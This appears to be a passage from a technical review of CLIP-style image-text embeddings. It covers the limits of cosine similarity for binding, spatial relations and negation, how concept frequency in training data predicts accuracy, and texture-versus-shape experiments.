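The simplified world is a fair starting point, because a good arrangement for the real world would contain a good arrangement for the simple one. Kang and colleagues also assume that all object embeddings cancel out, which they justify by the symmetry of random directions. That symmetry brings the average of many random unit vectors close to zero, but not their sum. The sum of 500 of them has a length of about 22, far more than the 2.8 or so of the part that the proof keeps. The embeddings of M objects do cancel exactly if every pair has a cosine similarity of −1/(M − 1), which is as far apart as they can all be at once. Kang and colleagues assume this arrangement later, for negation, and it would justify the step here too.

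A more serious problem is that the proof treats the best place for an image as the only one allowed. The content condition only requires the image to be closer to the right names than to the wrong ones, and many embeddings satisfy that. In the example, a fifth number could record the pairing, with 0.1 for red cube and blue ball and −0.1 for the swapped version. The cosine similarity between the two images falls from 1 to 0.99. Both still score about 0.63 for "cube" and for "ball", and 0 for any absent object that has a direction of its own. If each caption has the same embedding as its image, each image also ranks first for its own caption. This arrangement meets the conditions for objects, attributes and binding in the table.

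Kang and colleagues tested a colour shift that included random noise and found that the two images remained almost identical. But that result doesn't violate a condition that only rules out exact identity, and an encoder that records pairings would shift the embeddings systematically rather than at random.

In *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders*, Lo (2026) restates the conditions for content and binding and shows that embeddings of N numbers can meet both for all scenes of up to N/2 objects, or 256 objects for a 512-number embedding. Lo arranges the object names so that a flat boundary can separate any group of up to N/2 names from all the others. Each scene then has a region of suitable embeddings, and a scene and its swapped version can occupy different points in it. Lo's conditions don't cover spatial relations or negation, but Kang and colleagues' proofs for these have the same gap.

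In a spatial example, a photo shows a dog to the left of a ball, both in the left half of the frame. A second photo, with the two swapped, shares its location, and a third, with the pair moved to the right half, shares its left-to-right order. The original should be somewhat similar to both. The proof assigns the second and third photos exactly opposite shifts because every caption it uses fits one but not the other, and no shift can be close to both. But the conditions don't require opposite shifts. Shifts of [1, 0] and [0, 1] for those two photos and [0.71, 0.71] for the original would satisfy them.

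In the proof for negation, the embedding of "not x" points directly opposite that of x. Reversing two embeddings leaves the angle between them unchanged, so "not chair" and "not penguin" are no closer than "chair" and "penguin", which violates the last condition in the table. Here too, a different placement satisfies all three negation conditions for simple object names. If every negated text also contains a shared "not" component, as large as the reversed part and perpendicular to all objects, "not chair" and "not penguin" have a similarity of about 0.5, and "chair" and "not chair" have a similarity of −0.71. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports evidence that CLIP's space already contains a direction for negation, and that shifting embeddings along it improves the handling of negation without retraining.

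Some of the negation conditions also require more than a search needs. To handle "not a dog", a search only has to rank photos without dogs above photos with them. The conditions also require a photo of a dog to be less similar to "not a dog" than to "giraffe", although both descriptions are wrong. Kang and colleagues mention but don't use a stricter reading, in which "not a dog" should have a similarity near 1 to every photo without a dog. That reading really is impossible to satisfy, because all photos without dogs would have to be similar to each other. If one text had a similarity of 0.9 to both a car photo and a beach photo, for example, the two photos would have a similarity of at least 0.62 to each other.

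### Limits that do hold

Suppose a text encoder registers only which words occur in a query, and not their order. Then "red cube and blue ball" and "blue cube and red ball" have the same embedding, and no image encoder can make up for it. Lo considers this the real core of the claim that CLIP can't bind attributes. A more general limit applies to any photo i and any two texts t₁ and t₂:

|i · t₁ − i · t₂| ≤ |t₁ − t₂|

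A photo's scores for two texts can't differ by more than the distance between the texts' embeddings, so a model can't score one text much higher than the other if their embeddings are close. A larger distance allows a bigger difference in scores but doesn't guarantee that the correct text scores higher. Lo checked how much this matters on SugarCrepe, a collection of photos that each come with a correct caption and a slightly altered one. Across 14 models, captions with two objects swapped were on average 0.27 from the originals, and the correct caption scored higher 65% of the time. Captions with one object replaced by a new one were on average 0.49 away, and the correct caption scored higher 93% of the time. Across the five types of alteration, the correlation between average distance and accuracy was 0.99.

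Binding attributes to objects also makes it harder for a score to capture which objects and attributes are present, though the conflict is less absolute than Kang and colleagues argue. Lo analysed a scheme that represents each object and attribute by a long list of 1s and −1s. The scheme multiplies the lists for "red" and "cube" entry by entry, then adds up the products for all objects in a scene. Because multiplication ties each colour to its object, the correct caption scores about 2/k higher than one with two colours swapped, where k is the number of objects. However, the product for "red cube" resembles neither "red" nor "cube", so a search for "cube" fails. Adding each object's own list to the sum makes that search work but halves the correct caption's advantage, to about 0.5 for two objects and 0.125 for eight.

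### Does CLIP really treat captions as bags of words?

Researchers often say that CLIP treats a caption as a bag of words, an unordered collection. In *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) tested this on computer-generated scenes with two coloured shapes or two coloured animals. CLIP chose the correct caption over one with the colours swapped 50 to 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

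The researchers then tested images and texts separately by training simple linear classifiers to read a named object's colour from CLIP's unaltered embeddings. With eight possible colours, guessing would give 12%. For the shapes, the classifiers were right 96% of the time on new image embeddings and 100% on new text embeddings. Part of this success doesn't require binding, because classifiers still scored 66% for images and 85% for texts on encoders that the researchers had deliberately trained to ignore which colour went with which object. The gap between 66% and 96% is the better evidence that CLIP's image embeddings record the pairing. Accuracy on images fell from about 90% with two objects to about 60% in crowded scenes.

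In another test, a classifier had to decide whether a picture full of green spheres and red cubes also contained one red sphere. A list of the colours and shapes present would not help, because it would already include "red" and "sphere". The classifier was right more than 80% of the time with up to 35 objects, while comparing the picture with written captions did no better than chance. In such scenes, the image embedding preserves the visible difference, but comparing it with search words does not detect that difference.

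Koishigarina and colleagues therefore tried to translate between the two sides. Their method, LABCLIP, multiplies the text embedding by a matrix A before comparing it with the image:

score = i · (A t)

The researchers trained only the matrix A, using captions with swapped attributes as wrong answers. Accuracy rose from 58% to 95% on the coloured shapes and from 50% to 94% on the coloured animals. Gains on real photos were smaller. Accuracy on SugarCrepe's swapped captions rose from 62% to 74%, close to the 75% of NegCLIP, a version of CLIP fully retrained on such captions. Recall@1 on COCO's everyday photos rose from 30% to 41%, but it rose just as much when the researchers trained the matrix without swapped captions. That gain must therefore come from training on COCO's captions rather than from better binding. LABCLIP was slightly worse than CLIP at classifying photos of single objects.

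A photo app could use LABCLIP without reprocessing its library, because LABCLIP changes only the query's embedding. For a given query, A t is a fixed list of numbers, and rescaling it to length 1 wouldn't change the order of the results, so a LABCLIP search is still a cosine search with one embedding per photo.

Kang and colleagues write that re-projecting CLIP's embeddings can't help, because two images at the same point will stay together. This is correct, so LABCLIP's success means that real CLIP embeddings of swapped scenes are not at the same point. The result contradicts their prediction about CLIP, but it doesn't show that one matrix can satisfy every condition for every scene.

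Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, found that CLIP's embeddings only partly fit the proof. Sums of whole-object vectors, such as one for "red lion", accounted for 84% of the variation in CLIP's embeddings of scenes with two animals, so the proof's first step is roughly true of CLIP. Sums of separate vectors for "red" and "lion" accounted for only 71%. When the researchers subtracted these separate vectors, a classifier could still identify 85% of the coloured objects but only 5% of the individual colours and animals. The proof therefore leaves out the part of a red lion's embedding that the separate vectors for "red" and "lion" don't supply.

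This extra part follows no simple rule. Small networks that learned to predict CLIP's image embeddings from lists of colours and objects got no more than 20% of new combinations right. LABCLIP had an easier task because its test scenes were new pairs of familiar objects. A red cube in a test scene, for example, would already have appeared with other partners in training. Uselis and colleagues also trained CLIP-style encoders from scratch on artificial scenes. When the training data included enough of the possible combinations, these encoders recognised unseen ones almost perfectly, even though they still used cosine similarity. Their embeddings fitted a formula that multiplies concept vectors, much as Lo's scheme does.

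CLIP's usual training does little to make it learn such a rule. In a normal batch, the wrong captions are about other pictures, so the words alone identify the right one. Lo proves that if one in 100,000 wrong captions were a swapped version of the right one, ignoring the pairings would raise the loss by at most about 0.000007, plus a term that becomes tiny when unrelated captions are easy to tell apart. Adding swapped captions may not be enough to fix this. Gurung and colleagues (2025), in *CLIP Won't Learn Object-Attribute Binding*, found that neither larger batches nor such captions produced reliable binding unless the training data had certain other properties.

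Pham, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026), in *No Hard Negatives Required*, trained SigLIP to match photos with short phrases such as "a red couch". Many photos contain a couch and something red, so recognising each word separately isn't enough to find the right match. The paper's supplement reports an average gain of 7.67% on SugarCrepe, and a search still needs only one embedding per photo. The paper states that merging an image into a single embedding completely loses the links between nouns and adjectives, which is hard to reconcile with Koishigarina and colleagues' classifiers.

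### "Beach without people"

Suppose embeddings have three numbers, for beach, people and street. An empty beach is [1, 0, 0], a crowded beach [0.71, 0.71, 0] and an empty street [0, 0, 1]. If the text encoder ignores "without" in the query "beach without people", the query embedding is [0.71, 0.71, 0], and the crowded beach scores 1 and the empty one 0.71. If the encoder subtracts some of "people", the query embedding could be [0.89, −0.45, 0]. The empty beach then scores 0.89, the crowded one about 0.3 and the street 0. A single query embedding can therefore express this request, but CLIP's text encoder rarely produces a suitable one. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not Just What's There*, note that CLIP matches "no dog" with pictures of dogs.

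Alhamoud and colleagues introduced NegBench in 2025 to test how models handle negation. *HANCLIP* (2026) describes its two parts as a multiple-choice test, with captions such as "This image includes A" and "This image does not include B", and a search with negation added to the captions. Kang and colleagues ran the multiple-choice part, where guessing gives 25%. On the questions based on COCO photos, two versions of CLIP scored 39% and 42%, and SigLIP scored 26%. NegCLIP, which was trained on captions with swapped words, scored 31%, so that training didn't carry over to "not" and "without".

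The search results look less alarming. According to *Negation Through Affirmation* (2026), CLIP's Recall@1 on COCO falls from 30.4% with the original captions to 25.0% with negated versions. This probably understates the problem for a query like "beach without people". A long caption with an added "no people" still describes the right photo in other ways, so an encoder can ignore the addition and often succeed. In a three-word query, the exclusion is half the request. The scores can also be too harsh. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem* points out that these tests accept one photo as correct and count other suitable photos as errors, whereas someone searching a holiday album with 30 empty beaches could use any of them.

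Tests of negation also cover different kinds of denial. *Omni-NegCLIP* (2026) distinguishes between denying something that is in the picture, which makes a caption false, and denying something that is absent, which makes it true. A search for an empty beach needs a model to handle both, because it must rank crowded beaches lower and empty ones higher.

Several methods from 2026 handle the denied part of a query separately. *Negation Through Affirmation* uses a small text model to find the denied part, matches the photo with the rest of the caption, then adjusts the score according to whether the denied object seems to be present. For "beach with no people", the app would search for "beach" and lower the score of photos that also match "people". The method also improved retrieval with SigLIP and SigLIP 2. Xiao and colleagues similarly predict how strongly to penalise a match with the denied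 content. *HANCLIP* changes the model's training instead. For the strongest model it tested, this raised the share of negated queries for which the right photo ranked first from 43.8% to 46.3%.

### Comparing words with parts of the photo

Kang and colleagues' proposed fix is to replace the single score with a table of scores. CLIP's image encoder divides a photo into 196 square patches and computes a list of numbers for each, plus one list for the whole photo. The text encoder produces a list for each word or part of a word. A standard search keeps only one summary list from each encoder. Kang and colleagues instead compute the cosine similarity between every text list and every image list, which gives a table of 30 rows and 197 columns that they call a dense cosine similarity map. The table preserves layout and word order because its columns correspond to places in the photo and its rows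 to positions in the sentence.

A small neural network computes the final score from this table. Words such as "left of" and "not" match no particular patch, so the method replaces their rows with fixed random patterns that the network can learn to recognise. The researchers trained the network on about 20,000 examples, including images and captions with swapped attributes or positions, and left CLIP unchanged. The table below shows their results with a network trained on COCO photos.

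| Test | Guessing | CLIP | Dense maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours of rendered shapes | 25% | 20.2% | 39.9% |
| Colours of natural objects | 50% | 63.1% | 95.7% |
| Attributes in everyday photos | 50% | 61.8% | 68.1% |
| Spatial relations (WhatsUp) | 25% | 30.5% | 63.7% |
| Positions in COCO photos | 50% | 48.9% | 72.4% |
| NegBench questions on COCO photos | 25% | 41.5% | 48.6% |

The largest improvements are in spatial relations and the colours of natural objects, and the smallest are in everyday attributes and negation. Part of the gain comes from training on examples that CLIP never had to distinguish. To separate this effect from that of the dense maps, Kang and colleagues trained a network on the same artificial images but gave it only the single embeddings. It scored 25% on WhatsUp, compared with 63% for the version with dense maps. This suggests that the maps contain useful extra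 information, but it doesn't prove that the single embeddings lack it. A different small network that did receive the maps scored only 29%, so a low score can also mean that a network failed to learn from the information it was given.

The method is less accurate than CLIP on some ordinary recognition tasks. Accuracy fell from 67.7% to 43.7% on a collection of 102 kinds of flowers, and from 82.6% to 79.2% on a collection of everyday objects. The method also needs far more storage. A 512-number embedding takes about one kilobyte at two bytes per number, so 20,000 photos need about 20 megabytes with one embedding each, but about four gigabytes with 197 each. An app could avoid this with a two-stage search like Facebook's, computing dense maps only for the few hundred best matches, but it would not find photos that the first stage missed.

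## Evidence from counting the training data

Cosine similarity allows more distinctions than CLIP learns from its usual training. What a model learns depends partly on the photos and captions it trains on. Several large collections of captioned photos are public, so researchers can count how often a concept occurs in them and compare the count with how well a model recognises that concept.

### How to count a concept in 400 million pairs

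In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024), Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues counted how often 4,029 concepts appear in five training collections. The largest, LAION-400M, has 400 million image-text pairs. The concepts came from 27 test collections. Some are category names such as "goldfish" or "abbey", some are actions such as "brushing teeth", and others are nouns from written descriptions, such as "man" and "hat" from "A man is wearing a hat".

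To search the captions, software reduced each word to its basic form, so that "dogs" counted as "dog", and indexed the captions by word. For a name of several words, such as "tropical kingbird", it kept only captions containing all the words. A tagging network called RAM++ checked every image for every concept, with the help of short descriptions written by GPT-4. The researchers accepted a tag only if the network gave it a probability of at least 0.7, which avoids false hits but misses some real ones. A concept's final count is the number of image-caption pairs in which it appears in both.

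The double check is useful because captions and images often disagree. In 5% of LAION-400M's pairs, the caption and the image shared no counted concept. In YFCC-15M, which comes from the photo-sharing site Flickr, the share was 36%, probably because many users there write about the occasion rather than what the photo shows. When the researchers checked 200 random pairs from each collection by hand, they judged 7% and 40.5% to be mismatched, respectively.

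### Equal gains need ever more examples

Udandarao and colleagues then compared the counts with the results of 34 models, ten of them CLIP models and the rest image generators. For the CLIP models, accuracy rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the count n:

accuracy ≈ a + b log₁₀ n

Each tenfold increase in examples therefore adds about the same number of percentage points, b. The table shows the average accuracy of four CLIP models with the same image encoder design. The columns group concepts by how often they occur in each model's training data.

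| Training collection | 0 pairs | 1–10 | 10–100 | 100–1,000 | 1,000–10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-3M (3 million pairs) | 4% | 12% | 17% | 27% | 39% |
| CC-12M (12 million) | 16% | 26% | 32% | 46% | 57% |
| YFCC-15M (15 million) | 21% | 25% | 30% | 39% | 46% |
| LAION-400M (400 million) | 52% | 52% | 57% | 61% | 71% |

In the LAION-400M row, accuracy rises by about 19 points from the second column to the last, while the count rises roughly a thousandfold, so b is about 6. At that rate, a concept with 1,000 examples needs another 9,000 to gain six points, and then another 90,000 to gain six more.

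For concepts with one to ten counted examples, average accuracy is 12% for the model trained on the smallest collection and 52% for the one trained on the largest. A bigger collection evidently helps with concepts that it hardly contains, presumably because the model learns about feathers, beaks and wings from other birds. Undercounting may also contribute. The model trained on LAION-400M is right about half the time on concepts with a count of zero, and the strict tagger probably missed some that do occur in the data.

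The researchers checked whether models recognise common concepts well only because a large collection is more likely to contain near-copies of the test photos. They took a version of LAION with 200 million images, removed the 50 million most similar to the test photos and tested a model trained on the rest. Its accuracy dropped considerably, but the straight-line relationship remained. The relationship also held for a model trained on 30 million artificial images and captions, in which concepts occur with different frequencies than on the web.

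Neither check rules out that rare concepts are also inherently harder to recognise. A bird species with few photos online may differ from its relatives only in throat colour, and a model might confuse them even with plenty of examples.

### "Let It Wag!": a test of rare concepts

More than two thirds of the concepts were very rare relative to the size of the collections. The same concepts tended to be rare across collections, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.97 between their counts. Udandarao and colleagues therefore built a test from 290 of the least frequent concepts, gathering 130,000 photos and checking them by hand. They called it "Let It Wag!", after the long tail of rare concepts. The median concept in the test has a count of 97.5 in LAION-400M. The concepts include eggnog, the letter opener, the wormsnake and several dog breeds, such as the Irish wolfhound and the Tibetan mastiff.

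All 40 CLIP-type models in the test did worse on these photos than on ImageNet. The accuracy of a large version of OpenAI's CLIP fell from 75.5% to 45.3%, although it had only 290 names to choose from instead of 1,000. The best model, trained on a carefully filtered collection, fell from 83.4% to 71.9%, so better models and data can narrow the gap. Part of the drop is probably due to harder categories, since the test includes many similar songbirds and closely related aircraft such as the Airbus A300B4 and A310.

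### Common words that break the trend

More examples don't always go with higher accuracy. In two of the smaller collections, accuracy dipped for concepts that occur more than 10,000 times. Udandarao and colleagues suggest this is because many very common words have several meanings, such as "watch", "fly" and "bear", while others are broad. "Dog" covers everything from a Yorkshire terrier to a golden retriever, so accuracy depends a good deal on which dogs the test contains.

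In *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-Training*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) also found that some frequent ImageNet categories had low accuracy, and left the cause for later research. The trend describes averages over many concepts, and a count alone is a poor predictor of the result for any one word.

### Familiar objects in unfamiliar company

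A model may have seen thousands of dogs and thousands of toasters but hardly any dog next to a toaster. To measure how unusual a pair is, researchers use pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(x, y) = log [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))]

Suppose a collection has a million captions, of which 10,000 contain "dog", 5,000 contain "beach" and 5,000 contain "toaster". If the words were unrelated, "dog" would appear with each of the other two in about 50 captions. If 200 captions contain both "dog" and "beach", four times the expected number, the PMI is log 4, or about 1.4. If only 5 contain both "dog" and "toaster", the PMI is log 0.1, or about −2.3. "Beach" and "toaster" are equally common, so the difference comes entirely from how often each appears with "dog".

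In *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, Qu and Xie (2025) calculated the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of word pairs in LAION-400M's captions, which measures how much more often two words appear together than chance would predict. They used the 21,718 words that each occur more than 10,000 times, so none was rare. They then used an image generator to make pictures of 200,000 pairs, each combining an object from an ImageNet category with something else. One prompt described a blueberry muffin perched on a marksman's vintage rifle.

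A CLIP model trained on LAION-400M had to name the ImageNet object in each picture. Its accuracy was 14 percentage points lower for the 5% of pictures with the lowest PMI than for the 5% with the highest, and the correlation between PMI and accuracy was 0.97. Because a single answer is either right or wrong, a correlation this high can only describe averages over groups of pictures. It shows that average accuracy falls very consistently as pairs become more unusual, but it doesn't show that PMI determines whether the model recognises a particular rifle.

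The image generator is a possible weak point because it also learned from existing pictures and might draw a rifle badly when a muffin is on top of it. Qu and Xie therefore also used real ImageNet photos, pasting a picture of another object, at most a tenth of the photo's size, in a random place on each one. The correlation fell to 0.75 and the gap to 10 points, but both remained substantial.

Larger models only slightly narrowed the gap on the generated pictures, from 14.8 points for the smallest of four models to 13.4 for the largest. Further training on edited photos cut the gap on new edited photos from 10 points to 1, but on the generated pictures it made hardly any difference compared with further training on ordinary photos. The model may have learned to ignore pasted patches rather than to cope with unusual combinations.

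The effect also appears in multimodal language models, which combine a language model with an image encoder. Qu and Xie tested LLaVA, an open multimodal model, and found accuracy gaps of 10 to 15 points on open-ended questions about photos. LLaVA was also more likely to answer "yes" to questions mentioning things that often occur together. The pattern was nearly the same whether LLaVA used OpenAI's CLIP, whose training data are private, or a CLIP trained on the public LAION-400M. Counts from public collections may therefore be a reasonable guide to models trained on private data.

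### Can CLIP handle combinations it has never seen?

*Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* reports more encouraging results for descriptions whose objects had never all occurred together in a CLIP model's training data, though each had occurred separately. These made up 17 to 44% of the descriptions in two standard collections of everyday photos, depending on the training data. CLIP found the right photo for them about as often as for descriptions with familiar combinations.

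The researchers could also predict success from the counts of the individual objects, using their geometric mean, which for two objects is the square root of the product of the counts. If one object has 10,000 examples and the other 100, the mean is √(10,000 × 100), or 1,000. Multiplying either count by ten raises the mean equally, but this takes 90,000 new examples of the common object and only 900 of the rare one. Improving such a search therefore takes far fewer new examples if they show the rarer object.

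Differences between the tests may explain why this result seems to conflict with the experiments on unusual pairs. A description that mentions four objects can be new as a whole even if the model has seen most of the pairs in it, and the descriptions came from real photos, which seldom show pairs as unusual as a muffin on a rifle. The right photo also only had to be among the first ten results, which is possible even if the encoder misses some of the objects. The studies suggest that CLIP can recombine familiar objects but loses some accuracy when they rarely appear together. The positive result applies only to recognising which objects are present, not to matching colours with objects, which was the problem in the tests with coloured shapes and animals.

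### What people leave out of captions

Some information is rare in captions because it seems too obvious or unimportant to mention. Linguists call this reporting bias. Someone who posts a photo of a match is more likely to write "at the game today!" than to say how many people are standing behind the field.

Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, measured this in LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion image-caption pairs. They searched the captions for relevant words, then read 100 matches of each kind to check for false matches such as "right of way", which has nothing to do with position. They estimate that 0.1% of captions describe where things are relative to each other, 0.1% contain a negation, 0.2% place the scene before or after an event, and 1.7% give the number of objects. By comparison, the word "black" occurs in 3.2% of captions.

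CLIP models trained on LAION had trouble with the same kinds of information. When they had to choose between four captions that differed only in a spatial relation, they were right 26 to 31% of the time, close to guessing. On captions with "not" they scored 12 to 13%, well below the 25% expected by chance, because they tended to ignore the word. They did better at counting, which is more common in captions, scoring 43 to 64% with nine possible answers. But the counting photos came from LAION, so some models may have been trained on them.

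Scarcity can't be the whole explanation, because even 0.1% of LAION-2B is about two million captions, thousands of times more than the usual count for a concept in "Let It Wag!". Relations are hard to learn partly because they have no constant appearance. Kamath and colleagues point out that black shoes and a black horse share a colour, whereas "before a game" looks nothing like "before an exam". Lo's analysis of CLIP's loss also suggests that a model can usually pick out the right caption in a training batch without learning how the objects in the caption are related.

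Kamath and colleagues compared CLIP models of different sizes, trained on up to two billion image-caption pairs. Larger models and more data brought no improvement on spatial relations or on "before" and "after", very little on negation, and slow progress on counting. Adding translated captions from other languages didn't help, so the omissions aren't limited to English speakers. The researchers also paid people to describe the same 100 photos under different instructions. Two of the 100 captions contained a negation when people followed the instructions originally used for the COCO photo collection, compared with 52 when the instructions explicitly asked for it.

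### Removing a concept on purpose

All the counts so far come from data as it was found on the web. Rare concepts may also be harder to see, have more confusing names or appear in worse photos, so a correlation can't show what would happen if only the number of examples changed. Removing a concept's examples from the training data tests their effect directly, because the concept, its name and the test photos stay the same.

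Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, did this with zebras, bananas, pizzas, umbrellas and toothbrushes. They used an image network trained to classify photos and a separate language model, neither of which had been trained on captioned photos. The image network could already recognise all five objects, and the language model had learned their names. They then trained small connecting layers on captioned photos, as developers do when they build a multimodal model, but removed every caption that named one of the five objects and every photo that probably showed one.

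They tested two kinds of small model and a larger one based on LLaVA. For the larger model they withheld ten further concepts, such as "violin" and "volcano", leaving five out of each of three training runs. The table shows how often the models named the withheld object correctly.

| Model | Concepts withheld | Full training data |
|---|---|---|
| Small model that matches photos with texts | 3.8% | 81.0% |
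| Small model that writes captions | 1.2% | 84.0% |
| Large model that answers questions | 21.5% | 87.3% |

When trained without captioned zebras, the large model described one zebra as a "black and white striped giraffe". It had evidently received the stripes from the image network, and its language model could still answer "What is a zebra?". The distinction was visible in the pixels and present in the image representation, but it was not connected to the word "zebra".

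This failure isn't inevitable. A simple mapping between English and Spanish word vectors can translate words that were not in its training data, because related words are arranged similarly in both languages. If images and words had the same arrangement, a model could learn where "zebra" belongs from horses and giraffes. Gideoni and colleagues argue that the arrangements differ because pictures and texts contain different information. For example, two city photos in their paper have an image similarity of 0.96, but the photos' captions have a similarity of only 0.44.

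The experiment is limited as evidence about photo search because CLIP trains its image and text encoders together from the start, whereas here both were already largely trained. Removing every example also doesn't show how accuracy rises between one example and a million, though an early run gives a hint. The researchers had filtered out "toothbrush" but missed "tooth brush", and the roughly 20 pairs that slipped through made the large model detect toothbrushes much more often. Similar leaks may also explain part of the large model's 21.5%, since stricter filtering roughly halved that figure.

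### Rebalancing the data

If examples matter but each additional one matters less, a developer could drop some examples of common concepts and make more use of examples of rare ones. CLIP's original data already had a limit of 20,000 pairs per search query. MetaCLIP, a later project that rebuilt this kind of dataset from public data, uses a similar rule. *PolyGen* (2026) explains that a concept occurring more often than a threshold t gets a sampling probability of t divided by its count, while a rarer concept keeps a probability of 1. With a threshold of 20,000, a concept with a million captions would have a probability of 2%.

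On "Let It Wag!", a MetaCLIP model scored 46.5%, compared with 39.1% for a model of the same design trained on LAION-400M. This doesn't prove that balancing caused the higher score, because the two collections also contain different pairs. OpenAI's CLIP had a similar limit but scored only 37.9%.

Liang and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison because they changed only the sampling. They used DINOv2 to sort training photos into 50,000 clusters of similar images. In one collection, some clusters had more than a million photos and others fewer than a thousand. If c is the size of a cluster, their method draws a number of photos proportional to

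c^α

With α = 1, every photo has the same chance of selection, while with α = 0, every cluster supplies the same number of photos. The best results came from α = 0.2, which reduces the ratio between photos selected from a cluster of a million and from a cluster of a thousand from 1,000:1 to about 4:1. Setting α to 0 gave a slightly lower score on ImageNet, 38.5% against 39.2%, perhaps because common subjects vary more and need more examples. The method also draws a new selection for each pass through the data, so the model still trains on much of the variety in the large clusters.

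With the same number of training examples from LAION-400M, the method raised accuracy on "Let It Wag!" from 31.9% to 42.1% and on ImageNet from 59.8% to 65.0%. On another collection, accuracy rose from 50.7% to 65.2% for bird species but fell from 83.7% to 74.7% for car models. Car photos are plentiful on the web, so the method, which thins out large clusters, may remove examples needed to tell one car from another.

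Developers of other kinds of models now use similar methods. *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025), a multimodal language model, gives more weight to images with rare concepts when selecting its 85 million training images. *JoyAI-Image* (2026), an image generator, keeps every image in categories with fewer than 100,000 images and only some of the images in larger categories.

### "Sunset" and a private dog's name

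"Sunset" probably appears in many training captions. Liang and colleagues show a cluster of training photos whose typical caption words are "beach", "view", "sunset" and "sea". If only one caption in 10,000 contained "sunset", LAION-400M would still have 40,000 of them, more than the most frequent group in the table of counts. Sunsets also look fairly alike, unlike scenes "before a game". But the word also occurs in the names of streets and colours, and the cluster suggests that many captioned sunsets show the sea, so sunsets behind office blocks may be rarer in the training data.

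A private dog's name is at the other extreme. If the dog is called Biscuit, counting the word in captions would be misleading, because it is common there but nearly always refers to food. The relevant count is the number of training pairs that link the name to this particular dog, which is zero if the dog's photos have never left its owner's phone.

Even many well-known people are missing from training captions. Udandarao and colleagues searched the captions of LAION-Aesthetics, a large collection used to train image generators, for 50,000 people listed in Wikidata, a public database. They found only about 10,000. Another collection, CC-3M, contains no proper names because its makers removed them.

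More web data would therefore help with eggnog and Irish wolfhounds but not with Biscuit. As with the withheld zebra, the image encoder may well register what makes the dog distinctive, but no caption has connected this to a name. The 20 stray toothbrush captions suggest that an owner may not need many examples to make the connection, although a toothbrush is a category, and telling one dog from others of its breed may require finer detail.

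## Experiments with altered and rendered images

The number of training examples helps predict which categories a model will recognise, but not which parts of a photo it uses. To find that out, researchers change only one thing in an image and check whether the model's answer changes. If a model recognises a dog on a lawn but not the same dog on a boat, the lawn must have contributed to the first answer.

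These experiments can mislead in two ways. An alteration may change more than the researchers intended. For example, blurring a dog's fur also softens the outline of its ears. The altered picture may also look unlike anything in the training data, so the model may fail because the picture is unfamiliar rather than because a useful cue is missing. Both problems have contributed to a long dispute over whether image models rely more on texture or shape.

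### A cat with elephant skin

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues tested convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which scan a picture with small learned filters and were then the standard design for image recognition. They first tried silhouettes and line drawings, and the networks did much worse than people. But CNNs cope poorly with unfamiliar kinds of picture, so this didn't prove that the lack of texture was the cause.

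The researchers therefore made 1,280 pictures with contradictory cues. They used style transfer, software that redraws one picture with the surface patterns of another, to give a cat the wrinkled grey skin of an elephant, for example. People and networks assigned each picture to one of 16 categories, and the researchers calculated

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

"ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture; increasing shape bias improves accuracy and robustness" (2019) compared people and networks on images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Shape bias is the percentage of answers that matched the shape, among those that matched either the shape or the texture. It was 95.9% for people, 22.1% for ResNet-50, a widely used CNN with 50 layers, and between 17% and 43% for three other networks.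 ResNet-50 classified the cat as an Indian elephant with a probability of 63.9%.

The same network can learn to rely more on shape. When Geirhos and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet photos repainted in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the category, its shape bias rose to 81%. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, traced much of the bias to the way developers prepare training photos. They usually crop each photo at random, sometimes to as little as 8% of its area, and a crop that small may show a dog's fur but not its outline. Using the centre of each photo instead raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4%. Combining larger crops, altered colours, blur, noise and longer training raised it to 62.2%, but accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photos fell from 76.6% to 71.1%.

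The formula also ignores answers that match neither cue. In Hermann and colleagues' tests, the ordinary ResNet-50 named the shape 11.7% of the time and the texture 48.4% of the time, so about 40% of its answers matched neither. The researchers also found more information about shape in the network's later layers than its answers reflected, so a network that answers "elephant" may still have encoded the outline of a cat.

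### Removing one cue at a time

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) identifies three faults in the original experiment. The "texture" in the pictures also included colours and pieces of outline. Style transfer spread this texture over the background as well as the object, which gave texture an advantage with networks that add up evidence from the whole picture. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons for the 16 categories, which may have encouraged them to think about shape.

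The cue a model follows when cues conflict may differ from the one it needs in ordinary photos, so Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time in 800 photos. They cut each photo into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the squares to disrupt its global shape, or used a 6-by-6 grid to disrupt local shapes such as ears and wheels as well. They reduced texture with a smoothing filter that mostly preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the photos to greyscale. Twenty people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose from a list of written names. The table shows how much of their original accuracy people and models kept.

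| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The standard ResNet-50 lost far more accuracy without local shape than without texture. Modern training methods more than doubled the accuracy it kept without local shape, and CLIP came closest to people overall.

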